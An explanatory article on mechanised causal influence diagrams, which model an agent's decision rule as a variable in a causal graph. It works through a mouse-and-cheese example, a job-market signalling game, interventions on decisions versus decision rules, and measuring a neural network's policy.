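# Mechanised causal influence diagrams: modelling an AI agent's decision rule as part of the causal graph

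## Causal graphs, decisions and decision rules

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what an agent, such as a person or an AI system, can observe and choose, what the agent is trying to obtain, and how these affect one another. AI safety researchers use such diagrams to work out what a system stands to gain from, for example whether a program that recommends posts could win more clicks by shifting its users' opinions. A mechanised causal influence diagram adds a variable for the agent's way of choosing, and one for every other mechanism in the problem, so that researchers can ask what causes the agent to choose as it does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) uses mechanised diagrams to define what an agent is, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) uses them to analyse situations in which several agents respond to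 each other. Both papers build on two older tools, the causal graph and the influence diagram.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables and an equation for each variable that depends on others in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob has settings from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the flame and the gas level have the same range, and the meat can come out anywhere from raw (0) to well done (3). The remaining variables are yes-or-no matters, with values 1 and 0. Three equations describe the grill:

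- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Causal modellers call these structural equations. The causal graph has an arrow into each variable on the left from every variable on the right of its equation. Flame has two parents, gas level and igniter, and one descendant, the cooked meat. The graph holds less information than the equations, since it shows that the flame depends on gas level and igniter but not that the two are multiplied. It is also acyclic, meaning that following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself.

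The equations are deterministic, so a structural causal model represents uncertainty by giving each variable an extra hidden input, called its exogenous variable, and putting a probability distribution over these inputs. For example, a leak in the hose could be a hidden input to the gas level. The equations and the values of the hidden inputs determine every other variable, so the distribution over the inputs determines a distribution over the whole system.

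The model is causal because of how it treats interventions. An intervention sets a variable's value by overriding its usual causes, and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, someone might pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match, so that a low flame burns regardless of the knob and the igniter. In the model, this replaces the equation for Flame with Flame = 1, which is written do(Flame = 1) using the do-operator. The intervention can change only Flame and its descendants, so if the gas is connected, the knob is at 3 and the meat is on, the gas level stays at 3 but the meat comes out rare instead of well done.

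Observing a low flame is different from intervening to make one. Suppose that the gas is connected, the igniter works, and the cook picks settings 1, 2 and 3 equally often. A passer-by who sees a low flame can conclude that the knob is at 1, so Pr(Knob = 1 | Flame = 1) = 1. The person with the kerosene learns nothing about the knob from the low flame, so Pr(Knob = 1 | do(Flame = 1)) = 1/3. Conditioning keeps all the equations and discards the cases that do not fit the observation, whereas intervening changes an equation. The two give the same answer to some questions. For example, meat on the grill comes out rare whether the low flame is observed or made.

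Whether one observation tells us anything about another depends largely on the shape of the graph, and d-separation is the test for this. Suppose the grill also has a pressure gauge that responds only to the gas level. The knob affects the flame through the gas level (a chain, Knob → Gas level → Flame), and the gas level affects both the gauge and the flame (a fork, Gauge ← Gas level → Flame). Both paths carry information until someone learns the gas level. A cook who already knows it learns nothing more about the flame by reading the gauge.

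A collider is a variable where two arrows meet head to head, such as Flame in Gas level → Flame ← Igniter. Here the behaviour reverses, because the gas level and the igniter are independent at first, but observing the flame can make them dependent. If we see that the flame is out and learn that someone pressed the igniter, we can infer that the gas is off. Observing a descendant of the collider can have the same effect, so finding that meat left on the grill is still raw would support the same inference as seeing that the flame is out.

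A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. Hammond and colleagues note that two variables d-separated by Z are independent given Z in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If Z does not d-separate them, they are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution, but not necessarily in the one being studied. The graph alone can therefore rule out a dependence, but otherwise shows only that one is possible. The same limit applies to later tests of incentives and strategic dependence based on d-separation.

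### Influence diagrams

Influence diagrams came out of decision analysis, the practice of advising people on hard choices. In *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy trace them to a 1973 project at Stanford Research Institute for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The analysts were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to see whether the agency should put more resources into intelligence. One of them, Miller, invented the diagram, and another, Howard, named it. A later paper by Howard and Matheson became the pioneering reference.

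The review's own example is an oil prospector who has to decide whether to drill at a site without knowing how much oil is there. Before drilling, the prospector can pay for a seismic test. The diagram has three types of node:

- Chance nodes, drawn as ovals or circles, are the things nobody in the problem chooses. Here they are the oil volume and the seismic structure.
- Decision nodes, drawn as rectangles or squares, are the choices: whether to test and whether to drill.
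- Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, are what the decision-maker wants to maximise. One depends on whether the prospector tests, the other on whether the prospector drills and how much oil there is, and the total utility is their sum.

The meaning of an arrow depends on where it ends. An arrow into a chance or utility node shows what that node's value depends on. An arrow into a decision node is an information edge, which many authors draw as a dotted line, and it shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing. The drilling decision has information edges from the testing decision and the seismic result, but none from the oil volume, because the prospector doesn't know the volume when deciding whether to drill.

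A chance node has a probability distribution for each combination of its parents' values. The diagram gives a decision node's options and information edges, but no distribution. Until someone supplies a distribution for the decision, the diagram does not determine how likely the prospector is to drill or what profit to expect.

A decision rule fills the gap by mapping each possible observation to an act, or to a probability for each available act. A decision is a single act, such as drilling at this site today. "Drill if the test looks promising, otherwise don't" is a decision rule, and it covers cases that may never come up. If the test has been run and has two possible results, there are four rules without randomness: always drill, never drill, drill only on a promising result, and drill only on an unpromising one. An onlooker who sees the prospector drill after a promising result can exclude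 two of these, but can't tell whether the prospector was following the test or would have drilled anyway.

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, pointed out that a decision rule has exactly the same form as the distribution that belongs to a chance node. Supplying a rule therefore turns a decision node into a chance node. Once every decision has its rule, the diagram is an ordinary probabilistic network, and the probability of any complete outcome is a product with one factor per node. Write D̃ for the decision rule at a decision D, and pa for the values of a node's parents. Then

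Pr(outcome) = ∏ Pr(v | pa) × ∏ D̃(d | pa),

where the first product runs over the chance and utility nodes and the second over the decisions. From this distribution one can calculate the agent's expected utility, and a rule is optimal if no alternative gives a higher one. The set of rules for all of one agent's decisions is the agent's policy. An agent with a single decision has a policy consisting of one rule.

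Koller and Milch used diagrams to represent games, giving each agent its own decision and utility nodes. In one of their examples, Alice wants an ocean view from the patio she may build, but her neighbour Bob's tree is in the way, so she considers poisoning it. Bob cannot see whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick and can pay for a tree doctor. Their main interest was computational. When landowners along a new road each decide what to build, the diagram grows in proportion to the number of owners, while the corresponding game tree grows exponentially.

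None of this requires the arrows to be causal. A decision analyst could reverse the arrow between oil volume and seismic structure, adjust the rest of the model to match, and give the prospector the same advice. But the reversed arrow would be false as a causal claim, because changing the seismic reading would not change the volume of oil. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) treats every arrow except the information edges as causal. It represents reinforcement learning, the training of a system by reward, with environment states as chance nodes, actions as decisions and rewards as utilities. In the basic case, an information edge runs from the current state to each action.

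Influence diagrams were also originally a tool for helping a decision-maker choose better, but *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used them to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems trained to optimise an objective. The utility in such a diagram is a kind of fiction, as the 2019 paper concedes, since a system whose parameters no longer change may receive no reward once it is in use. It is still useful for prediction because the system keeps acting as if it were pursuing the reward from its training.

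The 2021 paper also formalised the diagrams as structural causal influence models. Such a model has an equation for every chance and utility node, a hidden input for every node, and no equation for the decision. Adding the agent's policy as the decision's equation produces an ordinary structural causal model, in which do(D = d) has its usual meaning. The version with several agents is called a causal game.

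### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues introduce their ideas with a small decision problem. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and makes a decision D, to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse's new position X matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The diagram is the chain D → X → U.

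The mouse can reach the cheese in two ways for each choice, by landing where it meant to or by slipping into luck:

| Choice | Lands right and finds cheese | Lands left and finds cheese | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 0.7 |
| Left | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 | 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 | 0.3 |

No information edge enters D, because the mouse sees nothing relevant before it moves. One number therefore specifies its decision rule D̃, the probability r of going right. The mouse's expected utility is 0.3 + 0.4r, so the best rule is to always go right (r = 1).

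An outside observer can use that calculation to find which rule would serve the mouse best, but the diagram doesn't represent how the mouse came to have that rule or whether it would keep it in other circumstances. Hammond and colleagues make the same complaint about models of games in general, saying that theorists present a game as something to solve but leave the procedure that produces the solution out of the model.

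Two mice always go right. One learned to over many trials in which the cheese was usually on the right. The other was born with a habit of turning right and would do it anywhere. With the rule r = 1 filled in, the two mice have identical structural causal models, and each gets the cheese with probability 0.7. Interventions on D, X or U don't distinguish them either. For example, pushing either mouse to the left lowers its probability of getting the cheese to 0.3. But if someone started putting the cheese mostly on the left, and kept doing so, the first mouse could learn a new rule, while the second would keep turning right. The chain D → X → U can't show how the placement of the cheese affects the mouse's choice, because all its arrows run from the choice towards the cheese. To show the difference between the mice, the graph needs separate nodes for the decision rule, the iciness of the floor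 and the placement of the cheese, with arrows among them.

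## Adding a node for every mechanism

To mechanise the mouse's diagram, a modeller starts with the chain D → X → U and gives each variable a new parent, called a mechanism variable. This determines how the original, object-level variable depends on its other parents. The mouse's position X gets the parent X̃, whose value is the probability p that the mouse lands where it meant to. The utility U gets Ũ, whose value is the probability q that the cheese is on the right. The cheese has no node of its own, so its placement is part of how U depends on X. The decision D gets D̃, the decision rule, whose value is the probability r that the mouse chooses to go right.

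The value of a mechanism variable is generally a whole conditional distribution. For example, X̃ could have a value where the mouse slips half the time when it goes left and never when it goes right. One number is enough here only because the probability of slipping is the same in both directions.

The modeller then draws edges among the mechanisms by asking which of them would make the mouse change its rule. For any p and q, the mouse's expected utility is

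p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + r(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The mouse controls only r, so it should always go right if (2p − 1)(2q − 1) is positive and always go left if it is negative. The product is 0.4 in the original problem. If the floor is so slippery that p = 0.25, the product is −0.4, and the mouse should aim left to slide right. Moving the cheese to the left-hand square can reverse the best rule in the same way. The graph for a mouse that learns the best rule therefore needs two more edges, X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃. The graph for the mouse that was born turning right has neither, a difference the original chain couldn't show.

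The edge Ũ → D̃ summarises a history of learning, so it doesn't run backwards in time, even though the mouse finds the cheese after it moves. Kenton and colleagues derive an edge of this kind from ordinary causes, using a program that repeatedly picks a slot machine and collects a reward. In a graph of two rounds, the machines' payout rates affect the first reward, which affects the program's rule for the second round. If we leave the first round's choice and reward out of the graph, a direct edge remains from the payout rates to the later rule. We can then merge the two rounds' payout mechanisms into one node and the two rules into another, keeping the edge between them. Similarly, an observer can measure the mouse's D̃ by watching many trials after its learning has settled down.

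### Three kinds of edge

Kenton and colleagues define a mechanised structural causal model as a structural causal model whose variables divide into two sets of equal size, the object-level variables and the mechanism variables. Each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism parent, which specifies its relationship to its object-level parents. The graph has three kinds of edge:

- Object-level edges connect object-level variables, as in D → X. They may not form a cycle.
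- Functional edges run from a mechanism to the variable it controls, as in D̃ → D.
- Mechanism edges connect mechanisms, as in Ũ → D̃. They may form cycles.

The graph for the learning mouse has two object-level edges, three functional edges and two mechanism edges. No edge may run from an object-level variable to a mechanism, so where the mouse lands today cannot affect the rule it follows today. If the mouse could smell the cheese before moving, the modeller would add a node for the smell and an information edge from it to D. The value of D̃ would then be a rule for choosing a move given the smell.

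Once every mechanism has a value, the probability of any complete outcome is

Pr(outcome) = ∏ Pr(v | pa, ṽ),

with one factor for each object-level variable, where pa stands for the values of its object-level parents and ṽ for the value of its mechanism. This is the same distribution as before, except that the decision rule and the other conditional distributions now appear as values of variables.

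### Dawid's parameter nodes

In a 2002 paper on influence diagrams, the statistician Philip Dawid had already given every variable a parent of this kind, which he called a parameter node. Nothing causes a parameter node in his graphs. Kenton and colleagues note that he acknowledged possible links between these nodes but did not study them.

Even a node without causes can add causal content to a graph. In *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Dawid (2024) explains this for the intervention indicator, which is similar to the parameter node but simpler. The indicator for a variable A is either idle, meaning A takes its value naturally, or equal to some value a, meaning someone outside the system has set A to a. It has no probability distribution of its own.

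We can apply this to the oil prospector example, where Oil → Reading and Reading → Oil are equivalent as descriptions of probabilities. Adding a node F, which indicates whether someone has tampered with the instrument, distinguishes the true causal graph from the false one. In the true graph, F → Reading ← Oil, the reading is a collider, so the oil volume is independent of tampering. In the false graph, F → Reading → Oil, the path from F to Oil is open, so tampering could change how much oil is in the ground.

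A mechanism variable can take more values than an indicator, since it has one for every way a variable could depend on its parents. But if it has no causes, it can't represent an agent that adapts. A model with Dawid's parameter nodes can represent any combination of p, q and r for the mouse, but it can't express that r would change if p or q did.

Hammond and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both let decision rules have causes. In the version by Hammond and colleagues, the mechanisms of chance and utility variables have no parents, and every agent knows their values. Kenton and colleagues also allow edges into these mechanisms. For example, if a company builds a scoring formula from its users' past clicks, the way users behave affects how the score works.

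### Rationality relations

An edge into D̃ shows that the decision rule can depend on another mechanism, but not how. Hammond and colleagues specify this with a rationality relation, which lists the rules the agent might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. It must list at least one rule for every setting and can list several, which matters when rules tie. For example, if p = 0.5, the mouse lands at random whatever it does, so every r from 0 to 1 is equally good.

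The relation they use most is best response. Write m for the values of all the mechanisms other than D̃, and U for the sum of the agent's utilities. A rule d̃ is a best response to m if and only if

d̃ ∈ argmax over d̃′ of E[U | D̃ = d̃′, other mechanisms = m].

Here argmax means the set of rules that give the highest expected utility. The expectation depends only on the mechanisms, because together they determine the distribution of every object-level variable. For the mouse, the best response is r = 1 when (p, q) = (0.75, 0.9) and r = 0 when (p, q) = (0.25, 0.9).

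Other relations describe other agents. An agent that accepts any expected utility within 0.1 of the highest could use any r of at least 0.75 in the original problem. For the mouse with the inborn habit, the relation lists r = 1 for every p and q. The mouse's rule never varies with the other mechanisms, so the modeller can delete the edges into D̃. For best response, Hammond and colleagues give a graphical test of which edges are needed. They also point out that a relation could even describe an agent that minimises its expected utility. "Rationality" therefore means any assumption about how agents choose their rules.

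The best-response formula varies one decision rule at a time, so an agent with several decisions can satisfy it without following its best overall policy. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, and has forgotten its first choice by the time it makes the second. It earns 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and 0 otherwise. Going left both times satisfies the formula, because changing either rule alone would lower the agent's payoff, even though going right both times would earn more. This can't happen when each agent has only one decision. In that case, the combinations of rules that satisfy the formula for every agent are exactly the game's Nash equilibria, in which no agent could do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.

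### The hiring game

A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated system then decides whether to offer the worker a job, and its only input is the worker's education. Hammond and colleagues use this as their main example, and Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, describes it as a variation on Michael Spence's game of job-market signalling. The payoffs are as follows, with the cost of university still to come off the worker's payoff if the worker goes:

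| Type of worker | Job offer | Rejection | Worker's cost of university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Worker 5, firm 3 | Worker 0, firm −1 | 1 |
| Lazy | Worker 5, firm −2 | Worker 0, firm 0 | 2 |

T is the worker's temperament, G is the choice about university and H is the hiring decision. The object-level graph contains the chain T → G → H and edges into the two utilities. It has five variables, so the mechanised graph has five mechanisms. The value of T̃ is the probability that the worker is hard-working, which is one half here.

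The system's best rule depends on the worker's rule. Let h be the probability that an applicant is hard-working, given the applicant's education. Hiring earns the firm 3h − 2(1 − h) on average and rejecting earns it −h, so hiring is better when h is above one third. If hard-working people go to university and lazy people don't, the system should reject applicants without a degree, because they are all lazy. If both types go, or neither does, education carries no information about the applicant's type, so h is one half and the system should hire.

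The worker's best rule also depends on the system's rule. Suppose the system hires every graduate and hires other applicants with probability q. Going to university gives a hard-working worker 4 and a lazy worker 3, while staying away gives either of them 5q on average. Each decision rule is therefore a cause of the other, and the mechanism edges G̃ → H̃ and H̃ → G̃ form a cycle.

A cycle between G and H themselves would make no sense, because the hiring decision comes after the choice about university and cannot affect it. The rules, however, are general policies for responding, so each can adapt to the other, either over earlier rounds of hiring or because each side works out what the other will do. Keeping the object-level graph acyclic also ensures that any full set of mechanisms gives exactly one distribution over events.

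The cycle acts as a consistency condition, since the worker's rule has to be a best response to the system's and the system's to the worker's. Many pairs of rules fail it. Suppose that hard-working people go to university and lazy people don't. The system should then hire graduates and reject everyone else, but under that rule a lazy worker would gain by going, with a payoff of 3 instead of 0. Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of Nash equilibrium:

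- Nobody goes to university, and the system hires applicants without a degree. It can have any rule for graduates, because it never meets one.
- Everybody goes to university, and the system hires graduates. It would hire an applicant without a degree with some probability of at most 3/5, which is low enough to make university worthwhile even for lazy workers.
- Lazy workers stay away and hard-working ones go half the time. The system hires every graduate, and hires other applicants with probability 4/5.

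In the mixed case, both sides are indifferent between their options. A hard-working worker gets 4 with a degree and 5 × 4/5 = 4 without one. One third of applicants without a degree are hard-working, so the firm does equally well by hiring or rejecting them. The worker's expected utility is 5 if nobody gets a degree, 3.5 if everybody does and 4 in the mixed case. The firm's is 0.5 in all three cases.

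### No solution, one or several

A solution of a mechanised model is a set of mechanism values that satisfies all the relations at once. The hiring game has infinitely many solutions, because two of its three kinds of equilibrium leave a probability free to vary. Other games have one solution or none. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If the players can use only deterministic rules, the game has no solution, because the losing player would switch. If they can randomise, the only solution is for both to show heads with probability one half.

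Hammond and colleagues cite Koller and Milch's guarantee that a game with sufficient recall has at least one Nash equilibrium in which agents randomise separately at each decision. Sufficient recall means that no agent's own decision rules depend on one another in a cycle. The forgetful agent that chooses left or right twice fails this condition. Fox notes that a game with imperfect recall may have no equilibrium of this type.

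When a game has several solutions, a question about it can have several answers. For example, the worker's expected utility, given that the worker went to university, is either 3.5 or 4, depending on the equilibrium. The observation rules out the equilibria in which nobody goes. If we also learn that the worker's decision rule is to go regardless of temperament, only the equilibria in which everybody goes remain, and the answer is 3.5. Hammond and colleagues report the whole set of answers, or ask whether a statement holds in every equilibrium. They also allow a modeller to put a probability distribution over the policies.

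### Independent mechanisms

Much work on causality in machine learning assumes the principle of independent causal mechanisms. As Kenton and colleagues state it, the principle is that changing one mechanism does not change any other, and knowing one gives no information about any other. In their example, a mountainous country and a flat one have different distributions of altitude, but the same physical law relates altitude to air temperature in both.

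The learning mouse violates both parts. Permanently moving the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule. And an observer who knows that p = 0.75 and sees that the mouse always goes right can infer that the cheese is on the right at least half the time. A researcher who measured how often the mouse went right would be wrong to expect the same frequency after moving the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for an agent's decision rule and for any mechanism that the best rule depends on. Methods that rely on the principle therefore apply only to systems without agents. They expect it to fail, for example, for sociological data and for data from reinforcement learning systems that are still in training. In Hammond and colleagues' version, it fails only for decision rules, because no other mechanism has causes in the model.

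### Relations, functions and labels

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a definition that differs from the two earlier ones in how it sets decision rules and represents utilities.

| | Hammond and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Jørgensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets a decision rule | A relation, which can allow several rules | A structural equation | A deterministic function |
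| Number of solutions | None, one or several | One, by assumption | None, one or several |
| Decision and utility nodes | Labelled from the start | Not labelled | Not labelled; utilities are functions, not nodes |
| Mechanisms that can have causes | Decision rules only | Any | Any |

Labels are useful to an analyst who already knows who the agents are and wants to work out what they will do. Kenton and colleagues leave the labels out because they want to discover from experiments which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

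Jørgensen and colleagues still use rationality relations, but to test whether a mechanism responds rationally. A function already determines how each mechanism responds to the others. A mechanism counts as responding rationally to a given utility if, for every setting of the other mechanisms, its function outputs a rule that the relation allows. The learning mouse passes the best-response test for getting cheese if its function gives a best rule for every p and q, however it breaks ties.

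Kenton and colleagues handle ties by assuming that each agent ranks equally good rules in a fixed order and picks the first. This makes each agent's response unique, but a game can still have several solutions. Suppose that the hiring system rejects applicants whenever hiring and rejecting are equally good for the firm. If everybody goes to university, the system hires graduates and would reject anyone else, so the worker's best response is to go. If nobody goes, the system hires applicants without a degree and would reject a graduate, so the worker's best response is to stay away. Both pairs of rules are solutions, so Kenton and colleagues have to assume separately that the solution is unique. That assumption is reasonable for the mouse but false for this version of the hiring game.

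## Intervening on a decision and intervening on a decision rule

Someone can make the learning mouse go left by pushing it left on one trial or by replacing its rule with one that always goes left. The push is the intervention do(D = left). It cuts the arrow from D̃ to D but leaves every mechanism unchanged, so the mouse will still follow its rule of going right on the next trial. Replacing the rule is the intervention do(D̃ = always left). This cuts the arrows into D̃ from the mechanisms for the floor and the cheese, but keeps the arrow from D̃ to D. The new rule can also affect any other mechanism that depends on it.

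No other mechanism depends on the mouse's rule, so both interventions lower the mouse's chance of cheese from 0.7 to 0.3. In the hiring game, the two interventions can have different effects. If someone secretly sends one applicant to university, the hiring system keeps its rule. If applicants in general adopt a new rule about university and the system can adapt, the system's rule may change too, through the edge G̃ → H̃. Kenton and colleagues note that one can view do(D = d) as a change to D̃ that affects D but none of the other mechanisms.

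### Moving the cheese

The distinction also applies to variables that no agent chooses. Suppose the probability q that the cheese is on the right drops from 0.9 to 0.1. If the mouse can adapt, it switches to going left and keeps its 0.7 chance of cheese. If q changes after the mouse has settled on its rule, the mouse keeps going right and its chance falls to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. The mouse that was born turning right has a 0.3 chance either way.

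| What happens to the cheese | Learning mouse goes | Learning mouse's chance | Inborn right-turner's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays mostly on the right | Right | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Moves left for one trial | Right | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Moves left for good | Left | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Moves left for good, then back for one trial | Left | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A permanent move is a mechanism intervention, do(Ũ = 0.1). A move for one trial is a soft object-level intervention, which gives U a new distribution, whereas a hard intervention would fix its value. Hammond and colleagues point out that earlier work treated a soft intervention on a variable as the same as setting its mechanism. They consider the two essentially equivalent when there is only one agent and it has sufficient recall. This holds for interventions on the mouse's own decision but not for interventions on the cheese, as the second and third rows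 of the table show.

The term "policy intervention" can mislead here. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it means replacing the rule behind someone's actions with a new one, such as a rule for adjusting a chronically ill patient's treatment. This changes only the equations for the actions, so in a mechanised graph it is a soft intervention on the decisions, and other agents' rules do not respond to it.

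### How an agent comes to adapt

Hammond and colleagues call mechanism interventions pre-policy and object-level interventions post-policy. The distinction depends on whether agents know about the intervention when they choose their rules, not on when it takes effect in the game. A person may only need to be told about an intervention, but a mouse has to learn about it from experience. Kenton and colleagues therefore describe both kinds in terms of repeated episodes, in which the mouse can adapt its rule only to what happened in earlier ones. A mechanism intervention applies in every episode, while an object-level intervention applies in a single episode after learning has converged, when it is too late for the mouse to adapt.

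The same idea applies to the slot-machine program. Marginalising the first round (dropping its choice and reward but keeping their influence) and merging the two rounds' mechanisms gives the edge Ũ → D̃. Observing the merged D̃ means observing the rule in round two, but intervening on a merged mechanism sets it in both rounds. The first rule also influences the second through the first choice, but merging would turn that influence into an arrow from D̃ to itself, which the framework excludes.

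By convention, an intervention on the merged Ũ sets the payout rates in both rounds, which gives the program a chance to learn from round one. Suppose machine A pays out with probability 0.8 and machine B with probability 0.2. The program picks at random in round one, then stays with its machine if it won and switches if it lost. It therefore plays A in round two with probability 0.8, and wins that round with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If someone swaps the payout rates in both rounds, the program usually plays B in round two and still wins with probability 0.68. A swap in round two alone is not an intervention on Ũ, and after it the program usually plays A, which now pays out less often, and wins with probability 0.32.

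### Causal questions with several equilibria

With one mouse and no ties, each intervention has one result. In a game with several equilibria, Hammond and colleagues report a set of results, as they do for questions about observations. They apply an object-level intervention after solving the original game, and a mechanism intervention before solving it.

Suppose someone forces a worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge. Being at university is then no evidence about the worker's temperament, so the expected cost of university is 1.5. If the system hires graduates, the worker expects 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. But in the equilibria where nobody goes to university, the system can have any rule for graduates. If it hires them with probability q, the worker expects 5q − 1.5. The worker's expected payoff therefore ranges from −1.5 to 3.5, and Hammond and colleagues give the two ends of this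 range. The forced worker is in a situation that never arises in those equilibria, so assuming that everyone plays a best response does not determine what happens next.

Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament, and the firm knows about it. A degree then carries no information about temperament, so the system's best rule is to hire everybody, and a worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. If the firm didn't know about the lottery, the expected payoff would again depend on the equilibrium, and could be anything from 1.75 to 4.25.

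The lottery also shows the difference between setting a decision rule and observing it. No equilibrium of the original game has workers of both types going to university half the time. Conditioning on that rule therefore leaves nothing to calculate with, whereas intervening to impose it gives 4.25. (Decision theorists dispute which operation an agent should use to evaluate its own options.)

Policymakers often need to predict the effects of mechanism interventions. Hammond and colleagues model a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers charging new and existing customers different prices. The ban restricts the pricing rules firms can choose, and the firms know about it. In a simplified two-firm market, new customers pay £206 and renewing customers £244 before the ban. The regulator expected customers to gain on average. In the model, the larger firm responds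 by charging everyone £288 and the smaller one £250, because 28% of customers never switch and it costs the rest £38 to do so. The average customer's benefit, after paying for the policy, falls from £52 to about £23. If the regulator also eliminates switching costs, both firms charge £224 and the benefit rises to £72.

A counterfactual question combines an observation with an intervention, such as asking what a worker who stayed away from university would have received by going. Answering it takes three steps: updating the hidden inputs to fit the observation, applying the intervention, and computing the result. In the mixed equilibrium, where hard-working people go half the time and lazy people never do, two thirds of those who stay away are lazy. Going would have cost such a worker 5/3 on average, leaving about 3.33. A worker picked at random and forced to go would receive 3.5 on average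 in the same equilibrium.

Games complicate this procedure because decision rules can be random. Suppose a hard-working person goes to university half the time. Infinitely many deterministic functions of a hidden input would produce this behaviour, and they can imply different answers about what that person would have done under another rule. Hammond and colleagues assume that agents randomise independently for each rule and each situation, so learning the random outcome under one rule gives no information about the outcome under another.

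The second complication is deciding which decision rules to carry over into the counterfactual world. An object-level change leaves them all as they were. After a mechanism change, one option is to solve the game again and ignore the observation's evidence about the original equilibrium. The other is to keep every rule that the intervention could not have affected, which uses more of the evidence but requires tracing the intervention's effects through cycles of rules. Hammond and colleagues give an algorithm for the second option but use the first for simplicity.

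### Who learns of an intervention

So far, either every agent could adapt to an intervention or none could. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, allow each agent to know about some interventions and not others. They also separate what an intervention changes from who knows about it. For example, making every worker hard-working changes the variable T, but both the workers and the firm may know about it and adapt.

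They build all interventions from four basic operations:

- fixing an object-level variable, by giving it a new value or distribution
- fixing a mechanism variable, which for a decision rule can mean changing how the agent chooses it
- adding an object-level variable
- removing an object-level variable.

Each of the four operations is provably a valid intervention, and every intervention is some combination of them. The second claim is simple to prove, because one can add all the variables of the new game, remove those of the old one and attach new rationality relations. The first operation is redundant, since removing a variable and adding a replacement has the same effect, but it is kept for convenience. Order can matter, because setting X to a and then to b leaves it at b.

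A second theorem covers games where agents may know about only some of the interventions. Whichever interventions each agent knows about, there is a sequence of basic operations that passes through the game as each agent sees it, undoing earlier changes where necessary. Their algorithm follows this sequence, solving the game at each stage and fixing the decision rules of the agents who will learn nothing further. The calculation is intractable in general, and they demonstrate it only on small examples.

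One example concerns commitment. A leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right, without seeing the leader's choice. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader goes top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader goes bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the only equilibrium is top and left, which gives the leader 2. But if the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower's best response is right, and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to bottom in secret, the follower still goes left and the leader gets only 1. The leader makes the same move in both cases, and gains only when the follower's rule can respond. Mishra and colleagues calculate that the best commitment is a random rule that chooses top with probability 2/3, which gives the leader about 3.67 on average.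 The follower is then indifferent between left and right, so the leader gets this payoff only if the follower chooses right.

Another example is a prisoner's dilemma in which Alice and Bob each get one year in jail if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets five years. Someone tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection now both look like equilibria to Alice, but Bob still defects. If Alice is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5, even though the only change was a reward for cooperating.

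This result holds only if Alice assumes that Bob has heard the same news. If she knew that he hadn't, she would expect him to defect and would do the same. Behaviour therefore depends both on which interventions each agent knows about and on what agents believe about each other's knowledge. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) extends multi-agent influence diagrams to represent such beliefs, including mistaken ones.

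### Setting the policy of a neural network

All these calculations assume that someone can measure and set a decision rule. Kenton and colleagues accept that a variable's causal relationships are well defined only if it is clear how to measure and set that variable, and they apply this requirement to mechanisms too. Their account, which relies on repeated episodes, needs more detail before it applies to a trained neural network.

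The procedure is straightforward when the mouse is a small network in a simulation. To measure D̃, a researcher can switch off learning, run 10,000 trials and count how often the network goes right, which gives r to within about one percentage point. To set D̃, the researcher can replace the network with a line of code that always moves the mouse left. To intervene on Ũ and see the effect on D̃, the researcher has to retrain the network from scratch with the cheese moved in every trial, then measure the new rule. Moving the cheese only after training is an object-level intervention, because the network can no longer learn.

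A large language model's decision rule is much harder to measure because it maps every possible input text to probabilities over replies, and no feasible number of trials covers every input. Two rules that agree on every tested input may still differ on others.

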